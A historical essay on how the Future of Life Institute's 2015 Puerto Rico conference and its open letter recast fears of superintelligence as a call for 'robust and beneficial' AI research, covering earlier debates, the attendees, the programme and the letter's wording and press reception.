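# How the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar conferences presented AI risk as "beneficial AI"

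## How AI risk was discussed before 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit from the Boston area, held two private conferences on the future of artificial intelligence, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The guests were AI researchers, company founders and people who feared that AI might one day escape human control. The first conference produced an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, and the second produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Mainstream researchers and company founders signed both. Only a few years earlier, almost everyone who feared runaway AI had been outside the field, and they had their own vocabulary for it.

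### The vocabulary and where it came from

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defined the central term, *superintelligence*, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them). His case for expecting a superintelligence rested largely on a calculation about hardware. He estimated the brain's capacity at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, projected the growth of computing power, and concluded that the fastest supercomputers would match a brain at some point between 2004 and 2024.

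An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and ability would climb without further human work. This reasoning doesn't establish how fast or how far the climb would go. Ability could keep rising forever and still level off below some ceiling, so a sceptic can accept each of Good's steps and expect nothing dramatic.

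*Existential risk* covers more than extinction. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice for followers of the pro-nanotechnology Foresight Institute, Bostrom applied the term to any way in which humankind could die out "or have its potential permanently destroyed". This would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose all say over what happens to them.

*Friendly AI*, the older of two names for the remedy, means an advanced AI that reliably has a good effect on humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem, said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". *Value alignment*, the later name, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit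 human values. An AI could be dangerous without any malice. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2015), compared the danger to the one ants face from people, who do not generally hate ants but would still destroy an anthill on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam.

These ideas developed largely outside computer science departments. Some came from transhumanists, who want to use technology to take human beings past their biological limits. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's paper on extinction scenarios, appeared in a transhumanist journal in 2002. Other ideas came from writing on the *singularity*, the word that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge used for the moment when people create smarter-than-human machines and the "human era will be ended". The inventor Ray Kurzweil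 made much the same forecast but expected longer lives and greater wealth for everyone. By 2009, Silicon Valley had a Singularity University to prepare people for the singularity.

Many researchers thought warnings about advanced AI resembled a religious faith. Eric Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft, told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that technologists "are replacing religion". He likened their ideas to the Rapture, the moment when, some Christians believe, God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The warnings also had little to do with the researchers' own work. The same article opened with a robot that could open doors and find an electrical outlet. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings in those years came from outside AI and that researchers found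 them "too alarmist".

### The profession's own panel

Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the professional society for AI researchers, and felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement". In 2008 he commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Selman. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. After months of e-mails and phone calls, most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly to recall the 1975 conference there on recombinant DNA. One subgroup considered loss of control, another considered shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal use, and another considered law and ethics.

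*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report from August 2009 (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel still saw value in more research on methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that people could study how likely one was. These views are consistent, because checking that a complicated program does only what it should is useful whether or not any program ever becomes more intelligent than its makers. FLI's research priorities document quoted the panel in 2015.

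Panel members also suggested the opposite approach of telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and returning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". On this view, fear of superintelligence was mostly a public misunderstanding that experts should correct. The chairs wrote of sharing the rationale for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but the interim report does not give that rationale.

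Not everyone on the panel was comfortable, either. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told a fellow computer scientist what he expected, and the computer scientist described it in *The Singularity*, a 2009 post on the blog Computational Complexity. McAllester expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction" would follow, in which a computer makes itself better and repeats the process. He thought this could happen within a couple of decades and was certain it would happen eventually. The blogger disagreed because he thought human beings "are more than Turing machines". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* later included McAllester in a list of researchers who took the danger seriously, citing a newspaper interview in which he called the prospect an "incredibly dangerous scenario". McAllester said many people had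 supported the report's wording, but readers who saw only the phrase "overall skepticism" would not have known that the chair of the subgroup on control expected an intelligence explosion.

The exercise did not work well as reassurance. The New York Times reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligences and were more worried about criminals, lost jobs and robots that kill on their own, but its headline was about machines outsmarting man. A blogger at Computational Complexity, who knew several of the panel members, thought the piece read a bit like "a bad science fiction story".

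About five years later, Selman saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". The main cause was that machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that some other system would provide sight and hearing, but none did. Neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, began to provide them after getting several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale the field had never seen. More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but Selman found no consensus on what to do about it.

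Horvitz remained guarded in 2014, when he set up a study at Stanford, meant to run for a century, as a successor to the panel. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed loss of control as one of the study's eighteen topics. He expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced. His reason for studying superintelligence anyway was that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or how to make them less likely, so people could fund the study whether or not they thought the danger was real.

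### The warnings of 2014

Outside the profession the language was much less guarded. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), timed to coincide with a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the only AI researcher of the four, was prominent in the field as co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

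The article discusses autonomous weapons, then economic upheaval, then machines that out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons nobody can understand. Hawking and colleagues argued that AI's effect depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who hear from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. They complained that little serious research was under way outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four, including FLI. The article also has a hopeful passage about what people might achieve once AI magnifies human intelligence. FLI's open letter of January 2015 repeated that passage almost word for word but left out the sentence about the last event in history.

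FLI held its launch event at MIT on 24 May 2014. Its five founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also gave money to several organisations working on existential risk. One of their early plans was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and so make the subject more mainstream. From the beginning, they described the institute in terms of both a hopeful future and existential risk. The mission statement, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge printed in full in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), refers to "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future" and mentions no danger. The launch event was titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", and its panel covered topics from personal genetics to the singularity,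 according to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014). But CSER, which Tallinn had also co-founded, announced FLI to its readers as an "existential risk reduction organisation", and FLI's website said that the institute was working to "mitigate existential risks facing humanity", with human-level AI as its current focus.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. It described how a superintelligence might arise, how it might go wrong and how people might keep it under control, and called this quite possibly "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk*). At MIT in October, Musk said AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight.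 His most repeated line from that talk likened AI to "summoning the demon" (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

Researchers disputed these concerns. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI quoted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), attributed the worry to "a fundamental error" in which people saw real progress in one aspect of AI and overlooked how enormous a task it would be to build a machine with a will of its own. Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel who had co-written a well-known paper on the long-term safety of AI in 1994, replied in December 2014 with an essay arguing that AI will empower people, not exterminate them. MIRI responded to Brooks that Bostrom worked on a timescale of centuries and was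 looking for places to invest early. If that is right, the two sides disagreed less about the state of AI in 2014 than about how early to start preparing.

*Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015) reports a survey that the University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence conducted among its students, staff and alumni in response to that year's headlines. A little over 70 people replied, including eleven current or former faculty. Nine of the eleven said that AI would never pose a significant threat to human existence, and six said that superintelligence would never happen. Yet seven thought it worthwhile to fund research into AI's possible harms to society, so at least five must have rejected the threat and supported the research. Eleven people from one university cannot represent the profession, and the question about funding did not mention superintelligence.

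### Agreement without shared reasons

Legal theory calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Cass Sunstein (1995) set out to explain how people with deep moral and political differences manage to settle legal disputes. They agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation of it, without trying to settle the fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific.

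Residents of a street might petition for a speed bump for different reasons. One has small children, another can't sleep because of the noise, and a third thinks private cars have no place in a city. They might disagree about what streets are for, but they don't need to settle that. They all want the same speed bump and the petition asks for nothing else, so the council knows exactly what to build.

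Conversely, Sunstein (2007) pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that constitution-makers often agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, despite sharp disagreement about larger questions. If the petition had asked only for "a street that is good for everyone", the man at number 12 who wants to drive faster would have signed it too, and the council would not have known what to do.

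The Future of Life Institute's texts contain both what seem to be specific requests, such as for research into verifying software, and broader goals, such as making AI "beneficial". Some signatories thought superintelligence might end humanity, while others thought such talk was a distraction, so it is unclear what they agreed on by signing the same text.

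## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from the evening of 2 January 2015 to lunchtime on 5 January. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put the attendance at roughly 70 researchers. FLI later said about 80 people attended, and the caption to its group photograph names 79.

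According to Popular Science, the organisers had planned the meeting at least six months in advance, so they must have started by early July 2014. That was within weeks of FLI's launch and before Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book. The conference therefore didn't begin as a response to that autumn's headlines, though they may have made people more willing to attend.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as finding research directions that could "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". Tegmark was more direct in the epilogue to his book *Life 3.0* (2017), as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book. He wrote that the aim was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop "bickering about how worried to be" and agree on research projects that could start right away. According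 to the guide, he also wanted to make AI safety more mainstream. Tegmark wrote this two years later, knowing how things had turned out, but the plan matches what FLI's founders were already discussing in 2014.

### The funder and the rules

Most of the money seems to have come from Jaan Tallinn. FLI thanked Tallinn, CSER and itself together for "funding and organizational support", but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) named only Tallinn as the funder in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He was CSER's executive director and attended the conference, so he was in a position to know.

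Tallinn had connections on both sides. He gave money to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and had invested in DeepMind, a London company trying to build general AI. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) traces that investment to 2011, when Tallinn heard DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis speak at an AI conference and introduced himself. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million.

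FLI invited no journalists and didn't tell the press about the meeting. It also applied the Chatham House rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter, promising that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". The stated aim was a "candid and constructive" discussion.

Researchers had reason to fear being quoted on whether an intelligence explosion was plausible, whichever view they took. Researchers who called it plausible might sound like the people whose ideas Horvitz had compared to the Rapture in 2009. If they called it unlikely but added the usual scientific caution that nobody can rule it out, the press might print only the caution. The fear was reasonable, because even the conference's mild open letter was misrepresented. Within a day, as Tegmark complained, the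 media were describing it as "apocalyptic" and as a warning of a robot uprising. In San Juan, professors could think aloud about the subject, or say something foolish, without anyone at home finding out.

The same rules make the conference hard to study. Most speakers later posted their slides, and FLI published a list of participants, though that January it would not give Popular Science a complete one. But there is no public record of the discussions. Outsiders know about the mood only from people who chose to describe it, most of whom had helped to organise the meeting or gained from it.

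### The committee and the guests

FLI named a scientific organising committee of eleven. Four were from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind: Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a past president of AAAI, and Bart Selman of Cornell had chaired the 2009 panel that recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and FLI mentioned the panel beside both their names. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig, as FLI noted in both men's entries. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main scientific meetings. The other members were Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist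 at MIT; and Tegmark, the only FLI founder on the committee.

Nobody on the list of hosts came from MIRI, FHI or the other groups that had been writing about superintelligence for years. FLI didn't explain how it picked the eleven, so any account of its motives is a guess. An AI researcher who received an invitation would have seen that the hosts included the people who wrote the textbook the researcher probably taught from and the president of a conference where the researcher probably published. Because Horvitz and Selman were also hosts, nobody could take attendance as a sign of belief in an intelligence explosion.

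Some committee members had, however, worked on the older ideas. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Shanahan had just finished a book, *The Technological Singularity*. It's also unclear how much work some members did. Neither Horvitz nor Norvig appears in the group photograph or in the Future of Life Institute's list of participants, *The Future of AI* (2015), so they may have been members in name only and not attended.

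People outside the committee did some of the work. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed the conference among its own activities, with the role "Organizer / technical agenda author". János Kramár, one of FLI's local organisers, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010 and had run two MIRI-affiliated workshops in Boston in 2014. MIRI wrote a series of papers on its technical agenda to prepare for the meeting.

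The older groups were well represented. MIRI had at least four people there: Eliezer Yudkowsky, its executive director Luke Muehlhauser, and the researchers Nate Soares and Katja Grace. Bostrom came with at least four colleagues from FHI. Vernor Vinge also attended, as did Michael Vassar, a former head of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), and Neil Jacobstein, a former president of Singularity University. At least eleven guests worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and the young researcher Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI.

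Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun, the best-known critics of the 2014 warnings, are missing from both the list and the photograph. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that six weeks before the conference LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was at a dinner at Zuckerberg's house where the Facebook side tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears. FLI may have invited all three critics, but any consensus in San Juan was reached without the people most likely to object.

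### The programme

The conference had four themes, and Saturday morning began with a review talk on each. Ryan Calo spoke on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on "the long-term future of (artificial) intelligence". Russell, the textbook author, rather than Bostrom, was therefore the first person to present the long-term question to the whole room. Each theme then had its own three-hour session, with a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel.

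| Session | Time | Speakers | Panellists included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing the economic impact of AI | Saturday, 4 to 7 p.m. | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
| Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Sunday, 9 a.m. to noon | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
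| Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Sunday, 4 to 7 p.m. | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Law & ethics: Improving the legal framework for autonomous systems | Monday, 9 a.m. to noon | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

The timetable for Saturday and Sunday included more than two hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach" between the morning and late-afternoon sessions.

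The economics session was about what people could do now to get the gains from AI without too much harm to the labour market. This was a respectable subject with its own literature, and people could take part without a view on superintelligence.

Sunday morning was more delicate, because predicting when human-level AI will arrive raises the question of what happens afterwards. In a programme note, the organisers restricted the morning to whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. They left questions about what would happen next, whether machines would have goals, and ethics until four o'clock. Researchers could therefore suggest a date, such as 2050, without appearing to comment on human extinction.

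The four o'clock session had a question as its title, and its description began with "if": if an intelligence explosion happens, what are the likely outcomes, and what can people do now to improve the odds of a good one? Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was fiction could still discuss what would follow if it happened. The organisers also asked whether "friendly AI" was possible, putting Yudkowsky's old term in quotation marks.

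The line-up leaned towards the worried side, however. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk had all spoken of AI as a grave danger, as had the panellists Vinge and Yudkowsky. Selman was the only speaker with a record of doubting the danger. According to Wired, Tallinn described a lunch at which Hassabis had demonstrated his own program, which taught itself the arcade game *Breakout* and then played it with great efficiency. Tallinn admired the achievement but felt he was seeing "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", because the ability had appeared so suddenly. Hassabis had spoken at the conference that morning.

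Monday's session returned to practical matters. According to the programme, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the manufacturers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. Along with questions about liability and military systems, the session included the question "How can we ensure that autonomous systems do what we want?" Bostrom's book was largely about that problem, but the session presented it as a question for lawyers and ethicists about machines that companies were already building.

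The first effect of making the contested topic of an intelligence explosion one of four was on who might attend. An economist or a law professor could come for their own session, and so could an AI researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense but worried about unemployment. They would then be there for the session on the intelligence explosion at four o'clock on Sunday. A conference devoted to that topic would have drawn mostly people who already took it seriously.

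Giving the intelligence explosion three hours, on the same terms as the labour market, made it look like an ordinary subject on which experts differ. That was a higher standing than the AAAI panel had given it, but anyone who agrees with Bostrom that it may be the most important challenge humanity has ever faced would think equal treatment ranked it too low. Bostrom said in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that he was afraid researchers' new interest in privacy, jobs and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he allowed that building bridges to other communities might be useful.

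The long term received somewhat more attention than one session in four, however. The session on human-level AI was also about future systems, so they took up half of the themed time. The intelligence explosion session also had the most famous speaker and the slot just before the Sunday banquet.

The organisers meant to keep the contested questions out of Sunday morning, and they said so in the programme. They may have placed the intelligence explosion late to let people get used to each other first. This is an inference, but it fits Tegmark's recollections. He told The New Yorker that the guests were not people who are usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time Bostrom's session started, he said, they "were ready to listen to each other".

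### What changed, according to those who were there

The most enthusiastic account is MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published in July 2015. Its author arrived expecting to argue with people who denied that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". The post calls the conference the turning point after which AI researchers began to take the subject seriously, and predicts that some people will remember it as the birthplace of AI alignment as a field. MIRI estimates that fewer than five people had worked on the problem full-time a year earlier.

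This is worth discounting a little because MIRI published the post the day before it opened a fundraiser, and its supporters would want to hear that opinion had shifted. The consensus wording is also weaker than the objection the author had expected. A person can agree that "many challenges lie ahead" and still think superintelligence is not one of them.

Selman and Shanahan had both served on the organising committee, but neither sounded persuaded that an AI takeover was a major worry. Within about two weeks of speaking in the intelligence explosion session, Selman told Popular Science that a takeover was one angle people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work on defining the problem. Shanahan, who had been on the panel, was concerned with more prosaic effects that society would need to deal with within the next few years, according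 to Wired.

By July 2015, Selman and Russell had both become official research advisers to MIRI. Russell had been warning about AI in public since 2014, but for Selman this was a significant step, and it is better evidence of the conference's effect than anyone's memory of the atmosphere. He could think the danger remote and still help the people who studied it. MIRI also reported new contacts with DeepMind and with Vicarious, the AI start-up whose founders had spoken in San Juan.

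The organisers ran a survey at the conference asking how long it would take to build an AI whose reasoning was indistinguishable from a human's. Tegmark wrote that most of the AI researchers there put the chance of human-level AI within "our lifetime" above 50%. The New Yorker reported Sutton's estimate of a 25% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never happen. A month after the meeting, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that, according to most experts and surveys, human-level AI was "decades away at least" and possibly centuries. This is compatible with Tegmark's report, since a lifetime contains several decades, but it sounds like reassurance, while Tegmark's sounds like a warning. The New Yorker pointed out that the survey was unscientific, and people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it.

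Tegmark recalled that the assembled researchers "laughed hard" when someone mentioned the claim that people who worry about AI don't understand how computers work. In 2009, many of their colleagues might have agreed with that claim.

It is hard to tell how much of the change happened in San Juan. The New Yorker attributed the difference between the meeting and the 2009 panel largely to the sudden success of neural networks in the years between. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings also preceded the conference. MIRI traced much of its momentum to earlier summits and blog discussions. On this view, the conference brought together people whose opinions were already changing and let them find out that others' were too. That would still matter, because researchers with private doubts may keep quiet for years if they believe all their colleagues would laugh.

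Some attendees remained unpersuaded for a long time. Robin Hanson, the economist on the Saturday panel, was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute. In a later interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, AI Impacts asked him whether significant effort to reduce the risk from advanced AI was worthwhile. His first reaction was that "probably now isn't the right time".

The wider profession was also slow to accept worries about superintelligence. According to Metz, Etzioni told an audience in Palm Springs in March 2018 that starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. In the same article, Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at FHI, said that people could now talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Both could be right, since a topic can become respectable to discuss long before most people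 in a field think it deserves their time.

Wired was less enthusiastic about the San Juan meeting. It compared it with the 1975 conference at Asilomar, where molecular biologists agreed on safety standards that limited their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Wired judged that the biologists' meeting "had a much more concrete result". The AI researchers had a letter asking for more research and, soon afterwards, $10 million from Musk to help pay for it.

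## The open letter and its conflicting readings

FLI published its open letter on Sunday 11 January 2015, six days after the guests left San Juan. Bloomberg Business reported the following month that Max Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided news coverage was damaging the field's reputation. Both groups signed, but by the end of the week one signatory was describing the letter as a way to calm the public, and another was talking about disasters from which civilisation would never recover.

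### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has four paragraphs and fifteen sentences. The first four sentences are a short history of the field. They say that AI researchers have spent about twenty years on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive and act in some environment. "Intelligence" here means roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Methods from statistics and decision theory have brought AI closer to neighbouring fields and, with more data and computing power, have led to "remarkable successes" in tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. Most of the researchers who signed would probably have found this description of their field uncontroversial.

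The letter's second paragraph says that once a technology leaves the laboratory, small improvements become worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research. It calls this a "virtuous cycle". It then reports "a broad consensus" that AI research is "progressing steadily" and will probably have a growing impact on society. Few people would have disagreed, since "steadily" does not imply a sudden leap and an impact can be good or bad. The letter also argues that the possible benefits are huge, because human intelligence has produced everything that civilisation has to offer, and that AI might help to end disease and poverty.

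The letter mentions danger only at the end of its eighth sentence, where the drafters recommended research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". "Pitfalls" could mean software bugs or human extinction, so readers could interpret the word as whichever they feared more.

The third paragraph opens by saying that researchers should work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making it more capable. The drafters wrote that such considerations had motivated the AAAI panel of 2008–09. That is generous, since Horvitz set up the panel in response to alarming talk about the singularity.

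Later in the same sentence, the letter comes closest to criticizing AI researchers. It says the field had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". For example, a program that finds the fastest route across a city works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car.

In the eleventh sentence, the signatories recommend expanded research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial", and after a colon they explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the rest of the letter, they refer readers to an attached document with examples of such research, list the disciplines the research would need, from law and philosophy to computer security, and conclude that the work is important and timely and that some of it can start today.

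The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction", "existential", "risk", "danger", "safety" or "ethics". "Control" appears once, in the name of the engineering discipline control theory. The letter also contains no mention of human-level AI and no forecast of when anything will happen. The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down, refrain from building any kind of system or accept regulation.

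The worried side may not have conceded much by leaving out limits on research. Slate Star Codex wrote in 2015 that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with sceptics' repeated point that anyone who demanded bans on AI research was an idiot. That December, Stuart Russell and Tegmark replied to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that had dismissed people with their concerns as Luddites. They wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that their goal was not to slow AI research but "to ensure its continuation" by keeping AI beneficial.

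### "Beneficial" and its alternatives

FLI could have asked for "safe" AI. That word makes people think of injuries, and a machine can be safe by staying switched off. "Beneficial" is more demanding in that respect, because a machine that does nothing benefits nobody. But it is also less strict about harm, since a technology can be beneficial on balance and still kill people, as cars do. Someone who wants a guarantee against catastrophe is therefore asking for more than beneficial AI.

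*Ethical* AI would have raised the question of whose ethics. The word also covers researchers' conduct, and it can rule out a machine that works perfectly, such as a weapon that chooses its own targets. *Friendly* AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, is useful mainly for a machine so powerful that its goals determine what happens to humanity. *Beneficial* can describe a spam filter as well as a superintelligence, so a researcher could use it without taking a view on whether superintelligence will ever exist.

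"Robust" and "beneficial" are separate requirements. An early signatory explained in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that "robust" referred to the behaviour of AI systems and "beneficial" to their effect on humans. A system can be robust without being beneficial. For example, software that sets rents for a landlord may consistently do exactly what the landlord wants and leave the tenants worse off.

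The open letter explains "robust" and "beneficial" by saying that AI systems must do what we want, which fits "robust" much better than "beneficial". It also doesn't say who "we" are. This hardly matters to someone worried about a runaway superintelligence, because almost everyone wants to stay alive. But most of the difficulty with rent-setting software is that landlords and tenants want different things.

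### What a signatory agreed to

Signatories endorsed a few claims about the present, mainly that AI research is making steady progress and could do a great deal of good. They also recommended expanded research on making AI robust and beneficial, without specifying how much. They did not promise to do or fund such research or to change their own work, and they took no position on how much of the research should concern the distant future.

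In *Artificial intelligence*, Anders Sandberg (2015), an FHI researcher who signed the letter, asked, "Who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" He answered that researchers usually call a system useful if it performs a task well, such as translating or driving. They pay less attention to the knock-on effects, which he called "way messier". For example, translators lose work, and nobody knows who is liable for a faulty translation. The letter called for researchers to treat those effects as part of the subject.

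Sandberg thought that the most serious risks would come from very smart systems further in the future. But he also wrote that research on controlling complex systems "makes sense even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence or existential risk". Sandberg, himself a participant, was describing an incompletely theorised agreement. Tegmark made a similar point that year, writing that the most interesting question about AI was what people do about it, rather than what they think about it.

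### Who signed, and how many

LeCun and Etzioni had not attended the San Juan conference, but both signed the letter. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who with LeCun had done much to make neural networks work. Signatories from industry included Peter Norvig of Google, the three founders of DeepMind, a vice president of IBM Research and the chief executive of Nvidia. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the same letter, as did Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and at least four of Yudkowsky's colleagues from MIRI.

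Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the other researcher whom journalists regularly quoted as a sceptic, according to Slate Star Codex. Neither he nor Rodney Brooks is among the prominent signatories on FLI's page or the early signatories in AAAI's *AI Magazine*, which reprinted the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Their absence doesn't prove that they disagreed with the letter, since Richard Sutton, who had spoken in San Juan and was not a sceptic, is also missing from both lists.

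FLI probably sorted the list of signatories, with AI researchers at the top and the philosophers and MIRI staff well below them, although the magazine's editors wrote that they had printed the names in the order in which people signed. Russell comes first, followed by the president of AAAI and the two chairs of its panel. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are eleventh to thirteenth, Bostrom is forty-fifth and Yudkowsky forty-eighth. On the day of publication, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the signatories, along with Russell, Horvitz and staff from Google, but didn't name LeCun, Hinton, Bengio or Etzioni. It would be strange to leave those four out if they had already signed.

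The published signature totals differ because people counted at different times. CSER gave "over 70" on 11 January, and The Guardian reported more than 150 a day later. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds by 14 January. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), which called the letter "rather modest", gave over 6,000 later in the year, and *AI Magazine* reported "nearly 7,000" when its winter 2015 issue went to press. The text on FLI's page gives "over 8,000", but the page's counter shows 11,251. The page also dates the letter to 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late.

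Anyone could sign the letter online, so the signature totals are less informative than the names. The magazine's editors found artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals among the signatories.

### The headlines

News coverage on Monday 12 January emphasized restraint. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong because the signatories had made no pledge and wanted more research, not less. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, published on the technology news site CNET, Statt (2015) wrote that experts were pledging to coordinate progress so that AI "does not grow beyond humanity's control". The news agency AFP reported in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) that the experts were urging a renewed focus on "safety and ethics", though the drafters had used neither word.

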